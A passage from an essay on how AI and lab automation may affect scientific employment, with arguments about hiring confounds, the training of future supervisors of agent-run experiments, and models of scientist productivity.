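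Interest rates also affect biotech hiring. When they rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, young biotech companies found it harder to raise money. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022, so a fall in biotech jobs after that date is very weak evidence about AI's effect on employment.

A better test would compare jobs that have the same funding source but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Suppose advertisements for data analysts in university laboratories fell by 12%, while those for animal-care technicians in the same laboratories fell by 10%. Funding would probably explain most of the fall in analyst advertisements, and AI might explain the other two percentage points. If analyst advertisements had fallen by 40%, AI would be a much more likely cause.

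Demand for laboratory automation engineers is hard to track because US job statistics don't list them as a separate occupation. Companies building robotic laboratories are clearly hiring some, since they have raised hundreds of millions of dollars and spend part of it on salaries. But they may be hiring many of these engineers away from other laboratories, in which case pay would rise more than the number of people doing the work.

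AI researchers were leaving universities before the current boom. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If drug companies and AI companies now compete for people who understand both biology and machine learning, universities will probably lose more of them, including some who would have taught the next generation.

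### Who will train the next supervisors?

Junior scientists do much of the work that robots and agents are taking over. Hao and colleagues looked at what people reported contributing to papers and found that junior scientists mostly did technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data. Conceptual work, such as developing ideas and writing, made up a growing share of their contributions during their junior years, and 60% or more by the time they led projects.

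Doing technical work also teaches people to judge other people's results. When copies of the same mixture give different yields, as they did at Ginkgo, someone who has spent a year making stock solutions will suspect the solutions, but someone who has only read an agent's reports may not.

Even the supply of supervisors could shrink without anyone noticing for years. Suppose a field has 1,000 supervisors, 40 of whom retire each year, and one in four junior scientists eventually becomes a supervisor. The field needs to take on 160 juniors a year to replace the supervisors who retire. If it takes on 31% fewer, as the smaller AI teams would imply if the number of teams didn't grow, it will eventually get about 28 new supervisors a year instead of 40.

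Juniors take seven or eight years to become project leaders, so the number of supervisors would not change for most of a decade. Ten years after that, the field would have about 120 fewer. It could not fix the shortage quickly, because new recruits would need the same seven or eight years. The field might manage with fewer supervisors if each could oversee more campaigns, but only if they still had time to check the work properly.

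Smaller teams may be good for the juniors who do get a place on them. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* quotes an NIH proposal citing studies that link larger, more complex teams with worse careers for junior researchers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which describes a large randomised experiment, says that if AI can reliably criticise a draft's clarity, theory and use of earlier work, people may move into more conceptual roles, but some marginal collaborations may disappear. A student who mainly commented on drafts could move into more conceptual work or lose the collaboration.

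Agrawal and colleagues are more hopeful about the demand for scientists. They expect human judgement to remain essential in parts of research for about the next ten years, and AI to make the people who have that judgement more productive. In their model, a scientist's output depends on the product of their productivity at four tasks: finding questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. If AI doubled productivity in design alone, every scientist would produce twice as much, and hiring another one would be worth twice as much. Jones uses a harmonic average instead, under which the same improvement would raise output by only 14% if the four tasks were equally important.

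They wrote this in September 2025, and Jaffe and Sherburn's tests showed that AI has since become much better at choosing experiments. People are therefore indispensable to less of the research process, though AI's weak results on judging research proposals suggest that they are still indispensable to some of it.

Automation could help students develop judgement faster. A student who spends three months preparing samples before seeing a result can test only about four ideas a year. A-Lab's 2023 campaign took 17 days, so a student using such a laboratory could in principle see the results of about 20 campaigns a year. The student would learn much less from them if an agent made all the decisions. One simple remedy is to have students write down which experiment they would run next, and what they expect it to show, before they see the agent's choice.
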